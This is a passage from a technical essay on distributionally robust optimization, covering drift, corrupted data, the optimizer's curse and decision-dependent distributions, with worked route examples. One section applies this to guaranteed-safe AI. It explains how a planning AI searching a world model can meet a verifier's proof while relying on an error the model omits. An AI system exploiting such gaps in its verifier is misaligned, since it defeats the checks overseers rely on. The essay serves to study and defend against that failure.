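Later methods adapt faster. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reports coverage close to its 90% target even immediately after an abrupt change, when the other methods tested performed poorly. In one simulated setting, the new method's intervals averaged 2.9 in width, compared with 3.9 to 6.3 for four others that used the original update.

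A planner also can't tell whether an ambiguity set missed the true distribution, because that distribution is never visible. The planner can instead update the radius according to whether each certificate covered the average cost of the next batch of trips. Guo used an approximate distance instead, in a 1,500-step simulation with an abrupt change, where the true distribution was known. An adaptive radius covered the true distribution 94.9% of the time and took 123 observations to recover from the change. Exponential weighting covered it 94.7% of the time but took 292 observations to recover. A fixed conformal radius covered it only 59.3% of the time and never recovered. These figures come from one simulated sequence, so recovery times could vary a lot.

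| Method | What the planner has to assume | What it guarantees | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Wasserstein set | A limit on drift since each record | Coverage at a chosen confidence | The next period |
| Updating records with known dynamics | The dynamics, and limits on errors and disturbances | Coverage at a chosen confidence | One chosen time, or all times in a finite horizon |
| Markov-chain set | Fixed transition probabilities | A valid certificate for the chosen plan, with a failure probability that falls exponentially in large samples | The long-run average |
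| One set per regime | A complete list of regimes | At most, protection within those regimes | Until a new regime appears |
| Adaptive conformal updating | Nothing about drift | The intended share of misses | The long run, not any single period |

### Noisy and corrupted records

Records can be wrong even when the world they describe has not changed. Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, distinguish three sources of error: too few records, small measurement errors in all of them, and a small share that are completely corrupted. Collecting more data reduces only the error from having too few records.

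A KL ball handles sampling error efficiently but can fail with even slight noise, because shifting every outcome by a tiny amount can make the KL divergence infinite. A Wasserstein ball allows for noise, but Bennouna and Van Parys argue that covering sampling error as well may require too large a ball. Their set, like the smoothed KL ball, combines KL divergence with the Lévy-Prokhorov distance, but the planner sets separate limits on how far most records can move and on the share that can move any distance.

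For the route, suppose every recorded cost could be 0.04 too low, 2% of the records could be meaningless, and the KL radius is 0.0135. The adversary first adds 0.04 to every cost and sets the two lowest costs to 1, which brings the mean to about 0.36. Reweighting then raises it to about 0.39. With unlimited data, the KL radius could shrink to zero, but the worst-case mean would still be about 0.36.

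This set can also cover steady drift if the planner treats old records as noisy, but it will then be larger than necessary. If costs rise by 0.001 per trip, the oldest of 100 records is 0.10 out of date. A noise limit of 0.10 lets the adversary raise every record by 0.10, although the average record is only 0.05 out of date.

### Changes larger than any in the record

Most of these guarantees depend on a limit on drift that can't be verified from the data. Keehan and colleagues treat the drift profile as known in their theorems and suggest tuning it on past decisions in practice. Tuning finds a limit that would have worked so far, but no method that uses only past records can establish that the limit will hold, because the same records are consistent with very different futures.

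Suppose a new toll adds 0.30 to the cost of every trip. A planner who allowed for a drift of 0.001 per trip has a radius of about 0.145 and a certificate of 0.445, but the true mean is now 0.60. The toll also exceeds the disturbance limits that methods based on known dynamics assume, and it creates a regime that nobody listed in advance. Adaptive conformal updating keeps its long-run guarantee, but only by enlarging the set after misses occur.

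A long record without jumps does not show that jumps are rare enough to ignore. Even if jumps occur independently with the same probability before each trip, 100 trips without one show only that this probability is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. A 3% chance of a jump could account for more than half of an allowed failure probability of 5%. The record also gives no information about how large a jump would be, so any limit on the size has to come from outside the data, for example from someone who knows which tolls the city is considering.

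Monitoring can shorten the time that a planner relies on an invalid certificate. Suppose the planner knows that the mean has been 0.30, averages each new batch of trips and raises an alarm if the average is more than three standard errors above that mean. A batch needs about 4 trips to give an even chance of detecting a rise of 0.30, 36 trips for a rise of 0.10 and 900 for a rise of 0.02. By the time of the alarm, the total extra cost is about 1.2 for the largest rise and 18 for the smallest. Small changes can therefore do more harm overall because they go unnoticed for longer.

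After an alarm, the planner has few records from the new conditions. Ten trips give a 95% Wasserstein radius of 0.43, so the planner may need a cautious fallback plan until more data arrive. Like held-out data, monitoring can't detect the faulty logger's error, because it is in every record. Monitoring also helps only if the planner can still change course, so it is no use if the first trip after the change causes the disaster. Changes caused by the plan itself, such as congestion on a newly favoured route, may not appear in the record until the planner acts.

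## What happens when an optimizer searches for weak points in the set

A plan's certificate can be low because the plan is good or because the certificate is wrong. An optimizer that keeps the plan with the lowest certificate selects for both, so a more extensive search is more likely to return a plan whose certificate is too low.

### Why search ought to be harmless

Coverage seems to rule this out. The argument has three premises:

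- The ambiguity set contains the true distribution of outcomes.
- The true distribution is the same whichever plan the planner chooses.
- Each certificate is the highest expected cost over the whole set.

If all three hold, an optimizer could compare a million plans, or search for the set's weak points, without finding a plan whose true expected cost exceeds its certificate.

The logic is sound, but often one of its premises doesn't hold. Many radii guarantee a valid certificate only for one plan fixed in advance. A set with 95% coverage misses the true distribution for one dataset in twenty, and a set built from faulty records can miss it every time. A plan can also change the distribution, or lead to situations for which there are no data.

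The worst-case computation can fail too. If a neural network searches for the worst distribution, as in Seo and Bajcsy's robot experiments, an optimizer will favour plans whose worst distributions the network fails to find.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler gave the effect its usual name in *The Optimizer's Curse*. As Van Parys and colleagues note, Michaud had already described it in finance as error maximization, and machine learning researchers call it overfitting.

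The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in terms of values. For costs, let $c_i$ be the true cost of plan $i$ and $\hat c_i$ an unbiased estimate of it. Let $k$ be the plan with the lowest estimate and $b$ the plan that is truly cheapest. Then

$$c_k - \hat c_k \;\ge\; c_b - \hat c_k \;\ge\; c_b - \hat c_b.$$

The first step holds because no plan truly costs less than $b$, and the second because no plan has a lower estimate than $k$. The right-hand side averages zero because $b$ doesn't depend on the data. On average, then, the chosen plan costs at least as much as its estimate, and usually more.

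Smith and Winkler measured the size of this disappointment for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. It is 0.85 standard errors with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the options really differ, because the planner then picks the best one more often. Their original figures made it shrink too fast, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them. The figures below are for three options with evenly spaced true values, and the gaps and disappointments are in standard errors:

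| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Disappointment, original | Disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The original numbers match the difference between the winning estimate and the value of the best option, which is not always the option chosen. The correction matters for anyone who assumes that a planner who usually picks the best option can also trust its estimate. When the options' true values are two standard errors apart, the planner picks the best one 92% of the time, but the chosen option still falls short of its estimate by a fifth of a standard error on average.

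Shared errors reduce the optimizer's curse. If two estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the more attractive one is too optimistic 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, it is too optimistic 50% of the time. A faulty logger that leaves 0.04 out of every route's costs therefore adds nothing to the curse, although it makes every certificate 0.04 too low.

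### One hundred equally good routes

Suppose a planner chooses among 100 routes, each with a true mean cost of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20 between trips. The planner estimates each route's mean from an independent record of 100 trips, so each estimate has a standard error of 0.02. The lowest of the 100 estimates is on average 2.5 standard errors too low, so the best-looking route appears to cost about 0.25.

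The KL radius of 0.019, which gives a two-sided 95% interval for one fixed route, adds a margin of only 0.039. That is less than the average error of the winning estimate, and the winner's certificate is valid only 8% of the time. Dividing the 5% failure probability among the 100 routes raises the margin to 0.066 and restores 95% validity:

| Routes compared | Average underestimate of the winner | Validity with a margin of 0.039 | Margin needed for 95% validity |
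|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 97.5% | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 78% | 0.052 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 8% | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | below 0.1% | 0.078 |
| 10,000 | 0.077 | below 0.1% | 0.088 |

The last column grows slowly, so protection against a known list of plans is cheap. (These margins use the normal approximation, which is least reliable far out in the tails. Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no approximation, gives 0.195 for 100 routes.)

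A planner who covers the joint distribution of all 100 costs doesn't have to count the plans, but needs a larger ball because the distribution has 100 dimensions. If the costs were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the empirical distribution from any 100 days of records would be at least 0.47 from the true distribution in Wasserstein distance. A ball of that radius could add 0.47 to the estimated cost of any route, about seven times as much as the union bound adds. But it would also cover losses that nobody had listed, such as the cost of a plan that keeps several backup routes.

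The same problem arises when a planner calibrates before searching. Suppose the planner checks a margin of 0.033 on randomly picked routes and finds that it holds 95% of the time. If an optimizer then picks the lowest of 100 certificates, the chosen one is valid only 0.6% of the time. The calibration has to include the search, as in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's bootstrap rule, which re-solves for the best plan at each candidate radius before checking its certificate.

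Even then, the calibration holds only for a search of the same strength. A margin of 0.066 suits an optimizer that compares 100 routes. If the planner later upgrades to one that compares 10,000 equally good routes, validity falls from 95% to 0.6%, though the data and the method of setting the radius are the same.

### Bad luck and lasting errors

With a margin of 0.066, the lowest of the 100 certificates is still invalid 5% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the certificate of a route picked at random. When all routes are equally good, any invalid certificate is lower than all the valid ones, so the optimizer picks an invalid certificate whenever one exists. These failures are due to chance, and the 95% guarantee already allows for them. They are also small, since the chosen route's true cost then exceeds its certificate by only about 0.005 on average. The margin needed shrinks with more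 data.

An error outside the set is different because searching for the lowest certificate can make an invalid one much more likely. Suppose 95 of the 100 routes have accurate records, but on the other five the loggers leave 0.10 out of the cost of every trip, so routes that cost 0.35 appear to cost 0.25. A planner who picks a route at random gets a valid certificate about 95% of the time. A planner who picks the lowest certificate gets one of the five faulty routes about 94% of the time, with a certificate of about 0.29 for a route that costs 0.35.

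More data makes this worse. With 1,000 trips per route, the planner almost always picks a route with a faulty logger, because random error is no longer large enough to make an accurately recorded route look as good. A union bound doesn't help either, because it allows for random errors in 100 estimates, not for a logger that is wrong on every trip.

Here 95% of the certificates are valid, but the search almost always leads to one of the invalid 5%. A low overall error rate is therefore weak evidence that the chosen plan's certificate is valid.

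### Plans that change the distribution

A route's records show its cost only under the traffic it carried at the time. Suppose that sending a share $x$ of the city's other traffic down the route raises its mean cost by about $0.10x$. An ambiguity set built from the old records gives a certificate of 0.333 for every $x$, but sending all the traffic down the route would raise the true mean cost to 0.40. More records from light traffic would not reveal the problem.

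One remedy is to let the set depend on the plan. The planner can move its centre to $0.30 + 0.10x$ and, if the effect might be as large as $0.15x$, widen the radius to $0.033 + 0.05x$. The certificate becomes $0.333 + 0.15x$, so plans that depart further from past traffic need a larger benefit.

Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, tested how much it matters whether the ambiguity set changes with the decision. In one problem, a shop sets the prices and stock of several products. Mean demand for a product falls when its own price rises and increases when similar products become more expensive. They compared two moment-based sets, one centred on the demand expected at the chosen prices and one with the same centre at all prices.

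The main test had three products and 100 demand scenarios. Rahimian and Mehrotra repeated it with 25 training datasets and evaluated each plan on 30 test sets of 500 demands. The price-dependent set reduced the gap between true and predicted cost by up to 65% and average true cost by up to 11%. In a second problem, where opening a facility raises demand nearby, the true cost fell by up to 7%.

Both sets in the shop problem let mean demand differ from its nominal value by up to 50%, but the set whose centre ignored prices still performed worse than the one whose centre accounted for them. Allowing more spread in demand did not close this gap, and the gap grew as prices had a stronger effect on mean demand.

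The test favoured the price-dependent set, because demand in the test data responded to prices by the same formula that the set used. The results therefore show the value of knowing how people respond to a plan, and a planner who has to guess would gain less. Plans from both sets still did worse than predicted. Planning with the better set also took 2 to 25 times longer for medium and large shop problems and 2 to 12 times longer for facility location.

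### Plans that lead away from the data

A model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong at the decision an optimizer chooses. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) give a simple example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. A treatment's true benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 1 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops to 0 at the maximum dose of 1. The planner has unlimited, noiseless data, with doses spread evenly between 0 and 1, and fits a straight line through zero to it.

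The line fits very well, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.06. But it keeps rising, so the optimizer picks a dose of 1, where the line predicts a benefit of 0.995 and the true benefit is 0. A radius based on the model's typical error would be about 0.06, and the error at the chosen dose is more than sixteen times as large. Splitting the data doesn't help, because every split gives the same line.

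Richer models can fail in the same way. In a second example, an agency has sent almost everyone to city B and hardly anyone to city A. People with higher scores do better in both cities. Since nearly all the data come from B, a regression that penalizes large coefficients can't separate the score's general effect from an effect specific to B, so it splits the effect equally between the two. The fitted model therefore underestimates how much a low score hurts in A, and predicts that low scorers would do better there. The true gain from moving them is zero, but a second model trained on separate data makes the same wrong prediction.

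Bastani and colleagues then simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 US locations. They made the chance of finding work depend on the person and on the location, but not on the combination, so with every location full, no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. They trained a model on 33,000 past placements, then used it to assign 250 new groups of 1,000 refugees. Evaluating the assignments with such models produced false gains of around 60%. Published estimates of the gain for real refugee programmes range from 22% to 75%.

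The simulation shows that the usual evaluation method would yield a large estimated gain whether or not a programme works. As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that the real programmes fail. One of the original research teams has since estimated its programme's benefits without relying on a model.

That method is common. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 used a model to evaluate the decision, and 35 used the same model they had optimized it with. Three of the 53 used robust optimization with a ball around the estimated parameters. Such a ball protects against errors in the parameters if the form of the model is right. The form is wrong in the dose example, because a straight line can't both rise to 1 and fall to 0.

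### What guaranteed safe AI needs from a world model

An AI system that plans with a learned world model runs the same kind of search, and the range of plans it searches determines which parts of the model matter most. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, points out that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The survey gives the example of a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and chooses the path because of that prediction.

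Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the framework behind guaranteed safe AI. Alongside the world model, it has a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound showing that the system meets the specification according to the model. The framework makes several demands on the model's treatment of uncertainty:

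- The model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of what could happen.
- It should handle both uncertainty with probabilities attached and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single set of probabilities.
- Where people's behaviour is too complex to predict, it can list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier then checks the plan against each of them.
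- Designers should assume that conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations.
- People should be able to audit the model or monitor it while the system runs.

An ambiguity set is one way to meet the demand to account for Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale, and the top level requires a specification to hold in every possible world. That corresponds to the largest possible ambiguity set and brings back the extreme caution of pure worst-case planning.

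They also give a simple way to account for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that is safe for $n$ steps according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, this bound is 90%. But the error rate has to hold along the path the system chooses. If developers measured 0.1% on typical behaviour, but the chosen plan leads through situations where the model is wrong 5% of the time, the bound is only 0.6%.

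A capable planner can therefore satisfy the worst-case requirement while relying on an error outside the set. Suppose a world model for a delivery fleet includes a generous ambiguity set for traffic and weather but assumes a bridge can carry any load. Sending every truck across the bridge at once might have the best worst-case delivery time. The verifier's proof would be correct, because no distribution in the set includes a collapse. This can happen even if the planner has no intent to deceive and no representation of the bridge's real strength.

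Stronger search makes this more likely. If one plan in 1,000 relies on such an omission and looks better as a result, a planner that compares 10 random plans will encounter one about 1% of the time, while a planner that compares 10,000 almost certainly will. The danger remains if the planner pursues another goal subject to a limit on certified harm, because plans whose harm the model underestimates can meet the limit more easily.

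Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate model, so it should be possible to build one. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Both arguments are reasonable, but the guarantee depends on a reliable bound on the errors of the verifier's model, and an AI can predict the results of its own plans well without anyone having such a bound.

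### Defences and their limits

**Uniform bounds.** The planner can build the search into the radius. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, define the set directly by what it does to the available plans:

$$\mathcal P = \big\{P : \mathbb E_P[\ell(x,Z)] - \mathbb E_{\hat P}[\ell(x,Z)] \le r \;\text{ for every } x \in X\big\},$$

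together with a limit on the average squared size of the outcomes. To set the radius, they start from a concentration bound for one plan and extend it to the whole class. The radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, however many components the outcomes have. The approach also works for heavy-tailed, corrupted or Markov-chain data, if a suitable bound exists for a single plan.

For the 100 routes, the radius would be about 0.066. This would raise every certificate by the same amount, so the planner would get a valid bound but choose the same route. The guarantee also covers only the plans in $X$, not new kinds of plan that a system invents after the calibration.

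Like held-out trips, 100 new trips on the chosen route give a valid 95% bound no matter how many routes the optimizer compared. The margin here is only 0.033, but it rises to 0.052 if the planner tests ten candidates on new trips and keeps the best. New trips can't reveal the faulty logger's error, and some plans are too dangerous to test this way.

If past decisions were partly random, the planner can use inverse probability weighting. This method keeps only the cases in which the past decision matches the proposed one, and divides each outcome by the probability of that decision. The result is unbiased when those probabilities are known and the test cases are separate from the training data. But few cases match, and with 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone where a new plan would send them. In the refugee simulation, the estimates were too noisy to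 show that the gains were false.

To correct the bias in the chosen plan's estimate, Smith and Winkler recommend combining every estimate with a prior. If the routes' true means vary around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02, equal to the standard error, the planner should move each estimate halfway towards 0.30. An estimate of 0.25 then becomes 0.275. With the right prior, the chosen plan no longer does worse than its estimate on average.

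The planner can also use a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from the routes themselves. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, a similar paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's also took this approach. In the 100-route example, sampling error alone explains how much the estimates vary, so the planner would move nearly all of them most of the way to 0.30. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities come from when the planner has no such collection of similar options.

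*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) corrects the bias without a prior. It extends the Akaike information criterion, a standard penalty for overfitting, from choosing models to choosing decisions. For example, suppose the planner forecasts a route's cost with the mean of its 100 records. The forecast's average squared error is 0.0396 on those records and 0.0404 on new trips, because the mean is the number that best fits the old records. The criterion estimates such gaps with a formula and adds them to the error on the old records.

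The planner solves the problem only once, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation solves it again for every record. Iyengar and colleagues used the criterion to choose the radius of a chi-square divergence ball in a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 records, and the chosen radius had the lowest true cost. The plain average over the records was too optimistic, and five-fold cross-validation was too pessimistic because each fit used fewer records.

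To use the formula, one must know analytically what the cost is and how the plan depends on the data. The formula comes from a Taylor expansion, so it suits plans that change smoothly with the data, not plans that jump from one route to another. It also corrects an average over datasets, which helps in choosing a radius but doesn't give a 95% bound for the particular plan being considered.

Restricting the class of plans before seeing the data reduces both kinds of error. If the planner draws 10 of the 100 routes at random and considers only those, the margin falls from 0.066 to 0.052. In the example with five faulty loggers, the chance of choosing a faulty route falls from 94% to at most 42%, because 58% of such draws contain no faulty routes. However, the draw may leave out the best plan. Bastani and colleagues also describe methods that keep a new policy close to the one that produced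 the data, which gives up some possible improvement in exchange for better evidence.

Stopping early has a similar effect. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve the pressure to optimize further. If the planner goes through the 100 routes in random order and takes the first with a certificate below 0.40, it ends up on a faulty route only about 5% of the time. This works when some level of cost is good enough.

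**Routes with less data need larger radii.** Suppose 50 of the routes have 100 recorded trips each and the other 50 have only 25, which doubles their standard error. If every route gets the same margin of 0.066, the lowest certificate usually belongs to a route with few records and is valid only about 8% of the time. If the planner doubles the margin for those routes to 0.132, the lowest certificate is again valid 95% of the time, and the optimizer usually picks a route with more records.

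However, the planner must be able to identify where the data are thin. This is easy for a list of routes, because it can count the trips on each one. With a learned model that has many inputs, a situation can match the training data on everything the model measures but differ in an unmeasured factor that affects the outcome, such as the load on the bridge. Where there are no records, the only safe radius may be one that includes every outcome, and a planner that always avoids such plans collects no data about them.

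### Warning signs

A planner can solve the problem again at radii slightly above and below the chosen one. If a small change produces a completely different plan, then very different plans have almost equal certificates, and a small error in the radius can change which one is chosen. Such a switch is not proof of a mistake, since the planner in the two-route example switches to the steadier route at a KL radius of about 0.056 and loses only 0.05 per trip on average. The switch is more worrying if one of the tied plans relies on conditions that appear rarely in the record.

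A plan that stays the same at every radius isn't necessarily safe. In the route examples, the planner chooses the same route whatever the Wasserstein radius, even if that choice is based on data from a faulty logger.

Varying the strength of the search is another useful check. When the optimizer searches 1,000 equally good routes instead of 10, the lowest estimate falls from about 0.269 to 0.235, while the average on fresh trips stays at 0.30. If predicted cost keeps falling and measured cost doesn't, the optimizer is finding errors in the estimates. An estimate far below all the others also needs an explanation. Among 100 equally good routes, the lowest estimate should be about 0.25, and chance would almost never produce 0.20.

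A certificate that hardly rises as the radius grows also needs checking, because the plan may be robust or may depend on something that stays the same in every distribution in the set. In the delivery example, the set varies only traffic and weather, so no radius is large enough to include a bridge collapse. An engineer could find the error before the whole fleet sets off by checking what the plan requires of the bridge or by running a test with a few loaded trucks.
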